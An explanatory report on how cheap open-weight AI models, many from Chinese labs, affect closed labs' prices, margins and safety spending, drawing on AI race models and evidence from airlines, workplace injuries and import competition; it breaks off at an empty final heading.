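Kimi K3 costs 50 percent more than Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) found in a July comparison that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was roughly 90 percent cheaper. The large discounts come from a few very efficient models, many of them from DeepSeek.

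DeepSeek's permanent 75 percent cut to the price of V4 Pro widened the price gap between it and the American frontier models. At the prices of late May 2026, 100 million output tokens cost $3,000 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $2,500 on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and $87 on V4 Pro. (The Miami Herald gives $348 for V4 Pro, which is the cost at the old price.) The American labs did not quickly match the cut. Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, still cost $25 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per output token as GPT-5.4.

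Token prices can be misleading because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job. The testing firm Artificial Analysis therefore measures the average cost per task. In July, that was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Competition among hosts can also lower the price of an open model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 for V4 Flash, and the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

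How much customers lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. The Economist reported that the research group Epoch AI had found the strongest open-weight models to be months behind the best closed ones. In Amazon's tests, the gap was negligible for ordinary software engineering but very large for long tasks.

### Market shares on OpenRouter

The most dramatic evidence of pressure comes from OpenRouter. In 2025 closed models handled nearly 80 percent of its tokens, according to MIT Sloan's summary of a paper by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight share at 69 percent in a later, undated snapshot. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use.

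A lab's sales can grow while its market share falls. In May 2026, OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and top Chinese labs about equally. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled, according to The Economist. The American share of the two groups' combined use therefore fell from about 50 to 36 percent.

OpenRouter's customers also shop around more than most, whereas a large company may sign a contract with one supplier. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenRouter ranks models by tokens rather than revenue. One output token from Fable costs almost 180 times as much as one from V4 Flash, so a lab could collect most of the revenue with a small share of the tokens.

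Some companies have switched to open-weight models or built products on Chinese ones. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5. Companies have reasons besides price. In 2026 the US government's attempt to restrict Fable to American citizens made the model unavailable worldwide for three weeks, and The Economist reports that many companies tried open-weight models because they no longer wanted to depend on one lab.

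These losses are so far small compared with Anthropic's growth. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth might have been faster still without free models, but no one can tell from the accounts.

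### Other reasons why prices fall

A price cut lowers the gross margin only if the price falls faster than the cost of serving customers:

**gross margin = 1 − (serving cost ÷ price)**

AI would be getting cheaper even without subsidized competitors. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price cut the size of DeepSeek's, 75 percent, takes about six and a half months. The 20 percent reduction between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 takes about one month. Customers who stay with Opus get most of the progress as a better model rather than a lower price.

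Better chips explain some of the trend, and better software explains more. OpenAI has cut its inference costs by 50 percent, according to Tunguz, which would let it halve its prices at the same gross margin. Google trains and runs its models on chips it designs, which may make its inference cheaper.

Free models can also lower closed labs' costs. When Chinese developers publish an efficient design, closed labs can copy it and spend less on each request. The same release might therefore push down a closed lab's prices and, some months later, its serving costs.

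Closed labs also put heavy pressure on one another. Sacra says OpenAI competes for developers through aggressive price cuts. When Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, became unhappy that Anthropic had entered its market, it moved much of its model spending to OpenAI rather than to a free model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to OpenAI's impressive Astra model, several unpopular versions of Claude Opus, worries about how Fable retains data, and possibly the season.

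### How to isolate the effect of open weights

A researcher could compare closed labs' prices shortly before and after major open releases. The study would need a comparison group, such as tasks the new open model does badly, to separate the effect of a release from the general decline in prices. Suppose closed labs' prices fall in the three months after a release by 30 percent for ordinary coding, where the open model is a good substitute, and by 20 percent for long autonomous projects, where it is not. The difference of 10 percentage points would be an estimate of the release's effect on prices. The researcher would then need data on serving costs to work out the effect on margins.

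Several things would make the estimate unreliable:

- **Releases come in clusters.** In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling model on the 15th, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on the 16th and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on the 19th, so it would be hard to tell their effects apart.
- **Labs can see a release coming.** If OpenAI cuts its prices a month before an expected Chinese model, a comparison around the release date will miss the cut.
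- **Many price changes are hidden.** Anthropic lowers prices partly by introducing new versions and partly through contracts with individual customers, and neither appears as a change in the price of an existing model.
- **The comparison group may be affected too.** A lab that loses easy work has spare processors and may then lower its prices for hard work.

Either free models or competition from OpenAI could have forced Anthropic's $600 million of price reductions, and the available dates are consistent with both explanations. The reductions took effect around the time of Kimi K3's release, when OpenAI was also competing hard for the same customers.

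Nagle and Yue's study, often cited in this debate, compared the prices, performance and use of open and closed models. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run, yet customers still chose closed models for most of their work. This shows that a large price gap did not by itself take the market from closed labs in 2025, but not whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have charged more without open models. The later figures from OpenRouter also suggest that customers there have become much more willing to switch.

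### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A closed lab can lose a lot of business without its gross margin falling. Suppose the lab with $100 of revenue earns half from easy tasks and half from hard ones, and serving each half costs $25. A free model then becomes good enough for the easy tasks. The lab could cut its price for those tasks by 40 percent to keep the customers, or it could let them leave.

| Situation | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
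|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the free model | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50 percent |
| Lab cuts the price of easy tasks | $80 | $50 | $30 | 37.5 percent |
| Lab gives up easy tasks | $50 | $25 | $25 | 50 percent |
| Lab gives up easy tasks, and demand for hard ones doubles | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50 percent |

A lab that gives up the easy tasks keeps its 50 percent margin but earns less gross profit than it would by cutting its price. Gross profit matters more than margin for a safety budget. The last row is closest to Anthropic's recent experience, because growth in demanding work such as coding has more than made up for any customers it lost.

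Many companies already use cheap models for summaries, data extraction and routine coding, and keep expensive ones for the hardest problems. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's chief technologist, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheap models can cost up to 50 times less. If each hard query cost 50 times as much as an easy one, the closed labs' 5 percent would still bring in about 72 percent of the money.

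It is uncertain how long hard tasks will stay protected from free competition. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many advantages of the best closed models do not show up on public benchmarks, and that copying them through distillation has become harder. Much of the value of coding agents lies in their training environments, which a lab can hide. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but expects customers to stay longer because they have built Claude Code into their software development and compliance systems. If switching is that difficult, Anthropic can keep some customers even after a free model catches up.

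A shorter lead would also hurt a lab in a way that gross margin does not capture. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns high profits only until an open model matches it. To recover the cost, the lab needs $250 million of gross profit a month if its lead lasts 12 months, and $500 million a month if it lasts six. The lab could keep an excellent gross margin and still run short of money for research and safety.

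### Companies with other income

Google, Meta and Amazon are less exposed to this problem because they do not depend on selling models. Google can use Gemini to improve its search engine, office software and phones, and Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising. All three can therefore afford to charge very little for AI or give it away, which could also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT as a second source of income, but in August it expected only about $1 billion a year from them.

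Amazon earns money from both sides of the competition. It sells computing power to Anthropic, offers Claude to its cloud customers, and publishes its own open-weight model, Ergo. It also owns shares in Anthropic, and reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because those shares rose in value. If a customer switched from Claude to an open model running on Amazon's computers, Amazon would lose some income from Claude but still charge for the processors. Google is in a similar position. It has invested in Anthropic, which has committed about $121 billion to Google as a supplier.

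Anthropic, by contrast, has to pay for computing with model sales and investors' money. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Four quarters like its latest would bring in only $67.8 billion, although it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent, by value, of its largest computing contracts. If free models took a fifth of its sales, much of its computing bill would stay the same. In the simple example, revenue would fall to $80 and costs would remain close to $50, so losing customers would reduce profit almost as much as cutting prices by 20 percent.

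## What do economic models predict for safety spending when a free rival appears?

Economic models can predict either a rise or a fall in safety spending, because lower profits give a lab reasons for both. A lab that expects to earn less has less to lose from a disaster and less money for safety work that brings in no revenue. But if winning the AI race is worth less, the lab also has less reason to rush and cut corners on safety. The outcome depends largely on whether free models reduce every lab's ordinary income or the extra reward for being first.

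### Less to lose from a disaster

Franchise value is the future profit that a company would lose if it failed or caused a disaster. A lab with a high franchise value has a selfish reason to be careful, an idea that economists have tested mostly on banks. Let *V* be the profits at stake and *s* the lab's safety spending, both in billions of dollars, and let *p*(*s*) be the chance of a disaster that wipes out those profits. The lab chooses *s* to maximize:

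**(1 − p(s))V − s**

Assume, for illustration, that *p*(*s*) = 0.2e^(−*s*), so the chance of disaster is 20 percent without any safety spending and falls as spending rises. Another dollar of safety pays for itself as long as it saves more than a dollar of expected profit. The lab therefore stops when 0.2e^(−*s*)*V* = 1, which gives:

**s = ln(0.2V)**

| Profits at stake | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
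|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.5 percent |
| $100 billion | $3.0 billion | 1 percent |
| $50 billion | $2.3 billion | 2 percent |

When profits fall from $200 billion to $100 billion, the lab cuts safety spending by only 19 percent, but the chance of disaster doubles. The size of these changes depends on the formula. If the chance of disaster were 0.2/(1 + *s*) instead, spending would fall by 35 percent, from $5.3 billion to $3.5 billion, and the chance of disaster would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 percent. Lower profits lead to less safety spending and a higher chance of disaster under any formula in which safety spending reduces the risk.

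The lab in this model ignores everyone else's losses. If a disaster would cost the world $2 trillion, including the lab's own $200 billion, the best level of safety spending for society would be $6.0 billion. Liability can bring the lab's spending closer to that level. A lab with $100 billion of profits at stake would go back to spending $3.7 billion if it also had to pay $100 billion in damages. But a disaster that destroys a lab's profits may leave it unable to pay, so liability works best on companies with insurance or other income, such as Google.

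Even if it didn't affect prices, a free rival could weaken a lab's incentive to spend on safety, because someone might use a downloaded model to cause a disaster that leads governments to shut down the whole industry. If the chance of that is 10 percent whatever the lab does, the lab's own caution protects only 90 percent as much expected profit, and its most profitable level of safety spending falls by about $0.1 billion.

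*V* consists of future profits, so a lab's share price is a better guide to *V* than this year's gross margin. Anthropic's successful listing suggests that investors did not expect free models to destroy most of the company's value.

### Less cash for work that can wait

The calculation so far assumes that a lab can always raise money for spending that is worth its cost. A lab that cannot borrow freely has to compare safety with other urgent uses of the same dollar. Let *k* be what a dollar is worth to the lab in its best alternative use. The best safety spending then becomes:

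**s = ln(0.2V ÷ k)**

If the lab can raise capital easily, *k* is 1 and its safety spending doesn't change. If it is so short of money that a dollar spent on keeping customers would bring in $2, *k* is 2, and a lab with $200 billion at stake cuts safety spending from $3.7 billion to $3.0 billion. Halving its future profits would lead to the same cut. If the lab is this short of money and its future profits also halve, spending falls to $2.3 billion and the chance of disaster rises from 0.5 to 2 percent.

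The cuts would fall mainly on discretionary safety spending and other long-term projects. Research into how future models might deceive their developers, for example, brings in little or no revenue this year.

The cash effect should be weak at Anthropic for now, because the company has large reserves. OpenAI depends on new funding, so losing revenue to free models would affect it sooner.

### A smaller reward for winning

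In a race, a lab may neglect safety because caution takes time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents the best-known model of this problem, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it in a study of firms that agree to share extreme profits. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

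A team earns 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much worse a rival's win is for a team than its own.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore leaves the leader alone as long as *s* is no higher than:

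**s = d ÷ e**

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent.

By inference, free models could change both the enmity *e* and the lead *d*. If customers can get nearly the same product for free, winning brings less extra profit, so *e* falls and safety rises. But free models also help followers catch up, which reduces *d* and lowers safety. If *e* and *d* both halved, the leader's safety would not change.

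*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes such a race, in which each company's cut in safety gives the others a reason to cut theirs, possibly until winning is barely worth it. The outcome also depends heavily on who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores safety avoids a cost and develops faster, but only that team suffers if something goes wrong. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, one careless winner can harm everybody, so a team cannot protect itself just by being careful.

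*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that the lead matters. In its two-player game, risky choices sped up progress but added to a player's own risk, and falling behind led to less safe development. The Chinese publishers of open weights are generally behind the best American labs, so this finding applies more directly to them than to Anthropic or OpenAI. An American lab would face the same pressure only if a free model overtook it.

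*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies launch rather than how much they spend on safety. Two companies each decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it for a period first. The first to launch gains a larger share of the market, so both may launch too early even though they would earn more together if both waited. A smaller first-mover advantage makes this less likely.

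A company is more likely to launch too early when its system and its rival's have similar weaknesses. A head start is worth most if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise the rival would drop out anyway. Free models could therefore raise the risk of an early launch, because distillation and shared designs make the systems more alike, or lower it, because easy switching reduces the advantage of launching first. A company may also wait too long, in the hope that a rival's launch will reveal whether the technology is safe.

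Lower profits can by themselves make an early launch less tempting. If a lab earns $10 billion from a safe launch, pays $50 billion in damages after an unsafe one, and cannot learn more by testing, it launches whenever the chance that the system is unsafe is below 17 percent. If a free rival halves the profit to $5 billion and the damages stay the same, the lab launches only when that chance is below 9 percent. This is the reverse of the franchise-value effect, because the profit here is a reward for taking the risk, not something the lab already has and could lose.

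### Gan's model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race might speed up AI development. In its model, three labs each spend a fixed 5 percent of their computing power on safety research and choose how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. More capability research shortens the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

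A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps an ordinary business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent without the head start.

Labs race for two reasons. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that a faster lab takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, although the industry gains nothing because some lab wins the prize anyway. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each lab ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause its rivals.

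Gan combines the two in a "hurdle", the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. Hazard here is the risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. For racing labs:

**hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a prize worth half the total, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, the hurdle would fall to the discount rate, 0.25 percent.

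| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| They race, but the prize's share of value falls from one half to one quarter | 8 percent | 29 months | 49 percent |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| One rule sets the pace for all labs | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

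The first row is mostly an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The results are the differences between that row and the others. These differences shrink if the assumed danger is smaller. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for racing labs, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

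Gan's hurdle depends on the prize relative to the ordinary business, and not on how profitable the labs are overall. This matters a great deal for free models, which Gan did not include as subsidized rivals. The following cases are inferences from the formula:

- **Free models halve both the prize and the ordinary business.** The prize is still half of the total, so the race goes on at the same speed.
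- **They take away two-thirds of the prize and leave the ordinary business alone.** The prize falls to a quarter of the total, as in the second row of the table, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent.
- **They halve the ordinary business and leave the prize alone.** The prize rises to two-thirds of the total. The hurdle rises to almost 11 percent, and the labs put as much computing power into research as they can. The chance of catastrophe rises to about 81 percent.

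Today's free models already do easy tasks well. If those tasks count as the ordinary business and the hardest tasks as the prize, today's free models are closest to the last case and would make the race more dangerous. If free models soon matched every new frontier model, they would make the race less dangerous, because being first would be worth little.

Gan's model holds safety research constant, so it predicts how fast labs advance but not how much they spend on safety. When Gan raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power at every lab, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. The labs also increased capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which offset part of the benefit.

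### Why real releases fall short of full sharing

Gan's most surprising result is that openness can stop the race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. A lab that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so the extra work doesn't change its chance of winning the prize.

The hazard externality also disappears in this arrangement. Each lab contributes a third of the shared research, so it controls a third of the industry's progress and a third of the extra danger. Because these shares are equal, it weighs the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace, and the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18.

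According to Gan, real releases differ from this ideal in three ways: they come late, labs keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Even a short delay preserves some of the competition between labs. With Gan's numbers, a six-month lead, about the estimated gap between American and Chinese models, raises a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33 to 44 percent.

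The current releases are also one-sided. Anthropic can study what the Chinese labs publish, and its own unpublished discoveries give it a lead over everyone else, so it still has a reason to race. Chinese labs can learn something from American models through distillation, but only after a model is available to customers. And weights published without the training data and code share only part of the research findings.

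Restraint by a single lab has a similar weakness. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

### More competitors and smaller budgets

A free rival can affect a race by joining it or by taking money from the labs already in it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which these can have different effects. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom.

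When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which accelerates development and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster. Gan's model gives a similar result, with a fourth lab raising the hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 percent a month. A subsidized developer would have this effect only if it were competing to be first, and a company that gives away copies of older capabilities arguably isn't.

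The effect of smaller budgets on safety depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then afford to pursue both safety and capability. By inference, a free rival that reduced the labs' budgets would delay AGI in any market, but would make it more dangerous if there were few labs and less dangerous if there were many.

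Above the critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. A smaller prize might not stop such a race, because leaving would not make a firm safer.

State support can also help in this model, because a public project that puts safety before speed can make private competitors more cautious. Chinese subsidies would have that benefit only if the companies that receive them were unusually careful, which the subsidies do not require.

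Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown limit. In this model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. A new free rival might therefore make the race safer if it is as careful as the existing labs, and more dangerous if it is much less careful.

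### When competitors can slow down together

Labs can also watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*. The firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. They can race at the maximum speed of 1, or pace themselves so that capability and safety advance together.

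A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing.** The danger is too small to outweigh the profits from faster development.
- **Between that value and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last.** Both firms would usually prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down if the other will keep racing.
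- **Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down.** A leader would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

With *g* at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, for example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one case between those thresholds, Fudenberg and Koh calculated that a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced immediately. That difference of less than 2 percent is enough to keep the race going.

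The firms in this model maximize profit, but a subsidized developer may instead want prestige or national independence. If it would race regardless, mutual pacing would no longer be possible in the middle range, and a closed lab would slow down only above the upper threshold, which in this example is twice the lower one. This is an inference, and it assumes the free rival is close enough to the frontier for the closed lab to fear losing its lead.

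Lower profits alone would not change a firm's choice between racing and pacing in this model. If free models halved both firms' profits at every level of capability, both options would become half as valuable. Financial pressure could still encourage racing if it made a lab less patient. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that care less about the future are generally more likely to race, because the greatest dangers come later.

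Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead in private before its rival notices and responds. Open weights solve only part of this problem, since they reveal what a developer has released but not what it is testing internally. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models would help more.

Fudenberg and Koh, like Gan, take safety progress as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same limitation but sketches an extension in which each player chooses how much to invest in safety research, with diminishing returns. The racing models are therefore better at predicting how fast labs will move than how large their safety budgets will be.

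### Who pays for everyday safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety budgets directly, but only for ordinary accidents such as toxic language or bad advice, and it excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, one AI provider supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can pay for further safety training before they compete for travellers.

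Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. For example, if five agencies have similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training, each agency's safety level under his formulas is about 1.9 times the level that would maximize industry profit. But competition also reduces profits, which can leave agencies less able to invest, so more competition does not always increase safety.

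The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. A safer model saves every agency money, but each agency bargains over its fee and keeps some of the savings. If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power and the provider's safety training is only moderately useful for the agencies' tasks, the provider may invest about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they don't do this when they negotiate separately.

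Tsoy leaves open-weight competitors to future work. His equations suggest that if a free model's only effect were to give the agencies a better alternative in the negotiations, the provider's fee would fall, but an extra dollar spent on safety would add as much to the fee as before. The provider would therefore earn less but invest the same amount in safety, until its profits became so low that it left the market.

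The result would differ if the free model also weakened the provider's bargaining power, meaning its share of any gain from a deal. In the same example, cutting that share from one half to one quarter would reduce the provider's safety investment by about three-quarters. The agencies would make up for some of this with their own training, but they would have no similar reason to pay for research into catastrophic risks, since most of the benefit would go to people outside the industry.

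### Comparing the predictions

None of these economists modelled a subsidized company that gives away its weights, so the predictions in the third column are inferences from their models.

| Model | Main assumption | Likely effect of a free rival | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | A disaster destroys the lab's own future profits | Less safety spending | Expected future profits, for example from share prices |
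| Cash shortage | The lab cannot borrow freely | Less spending on work that brings no early revenue | Cost of raising money, and which budgets labs cut first |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Neglecting safety improves a team's chance of winning | More safety if the reward for winning shrinks faster than the lead | The leader's head start, and how much more a winner earns than a runner-up |
| Choi and colleagues | The first company to launch gains market share | Later launches if switching is easy; earlier ones if systems become more alike | Customers gained by launching first, and how often different models fail in the same way |
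| Gan | Labs compete for a prize and share the danger | A slower race if the prize shrinks most; a faster one if the ordinary business does | How much of a lab's value depends on being first |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety | More danger from a new contestant; the effect of smaller budgets depends on the number of firms | The number of serious contestants, and how labs divide an extra dollar |
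| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms observe each other while safety advances at a fixed speed | No change from lower profits alone; a faster race if the rival never slows down | How rivals respond when one lab delays a model |
| Tsoy | Business customers bear the cost of ordinary accidents | No change in the provider's safety investment unless its bargaining power falls | Accident costs, and how much more customers pay for a safer model |

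## Did safety suffer in other industries when profits fell?

Economists have tested several of these predictions in older industries, where accidents are common enough to measure. Airlines and factories tended to become somewhat less safe when money was short. Competition had more varied effects. American nuclear plants became safer, if anything, after they entered competitive markets, but Chilean vehicle inspectors passed many more polluting cars once they had a new rival.

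### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents reduce profit. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4 percent lower, at 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

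That average is imprecise, but the link between profits and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Good managers, who might produce both, are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this was because large airlines could raise money more easily, or because federal inspectors left them less freedom to cut safety. She also found no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978.

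This is the most direct test of whether thinner margins reduce safety. If Rose's average applied to AI, a fall of 20 percentage points in a lab's operating margin would increase accidents by about 21 percent. That is a real increase, but much smaller than the doubling of risk in the franchise-value example, where a lab's future profits halved.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, BYU researcher Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, according to BYU. Each 10 percent deviation from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. One possible reason is that small savings can help a company meet its target only when it is already close. If so, a newly listed company such as Anthropic might be more tempted than OpenAI to cut back on safety before a quarterly report, because OpenAI's losses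 are too large for small savings to matter.

### Scarce cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Companies with more debt had more injuries the following year. Debt alone is weak evidence, though, because companies with dangerous heavy machinery can borrow more against it. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

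- **A tax holiday in 2004.** American companies could bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- **The financial crisis.** Companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to replace it, and their injuries rose.
- **Changes in oil prices.** When oil prices rose, oil companies had more cash, and injuries fell at their workplaces outside the oil business.

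A change in cash flow of one standard deviation, equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets, changed injuries by 8.7 percent in the first test, 11.9 percent in the second and 8.4 percent in the third. Few companies experience a change that large. The tax holiday provided a little over a quarter of it, so it changed injuries by about 2.4 percent. The crisis test compared companies that already differed in other ways, and the oil test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. The three tests are more persuasive together than any one of them is alone because their results agree.

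Cohn and Wardlaw explain that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare, which makes it hard to justify to investors. They found that a company's market value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. If injuries caused that difference, companies short of cash were cutting safety work that would have paid for itself.

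When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more control over its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety then got worse, and attributed this to the cost cuts that creditors demanded.

Lower prices can also make work safer, because they reduce the reward for rushing. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines as world prices changed. Higher metal prices substantially increased injuries and safety violations, since every hour spent on safety cost more in lost production. But when a price change increased only a mine's cash flow, injuries fell. In these mines, the incentive to rush mattered more than the shortage of cash. The economic models predict the same two opposing effects for AI labs.

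### Competition from Chinese imports

Chinese manufacturing is the usual comparison for Chinese AI, and several economists have measured how its growth affected American workers' safety. In *The effects of import competition on worker health*, McManus and Schaur (2016) found that as Chinese imports grew between 1996 and 2007, injury rates rose in the competing American industries, especially at small workplaces. At the smallest, the risk of injury rose by 13 percent, which was as bad for workers as a pay cut of 1 to 2 percent.

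Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) also found that Chinese imports made American factories less safe. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to eight other developed countries. They concluded that safety fell because companies had less money for it and workers who feared for their jobs followed safety rules less carefully. The effect was weaker at companies whose products were harder to replace, which is encouraging for labs that sell long, difficult projects.

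*Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) reports the opposite pattern, with lower injury rates and a larger share of safe jobs in industries that faced more import competition. Both results could be true if imports eliminated the most dangerous jobs. Suppose 50 workers have a 10 percent risk of injury and 50 have a 2 percent risk, an average of 6 percent. If 40 of the dangerous jobs disappear and every remaining job becomes 13 percent riskier, the average falls to 3.8 percent.

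Evidence from exports fits the view that lost sales harm safety. *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?* (Li and Liang, 2022) estimates that an extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate by 0.7 percent. But none of these four studies separates subsidized imports from imports that were cheap for other reasons.

### Banks and subsidized rivals

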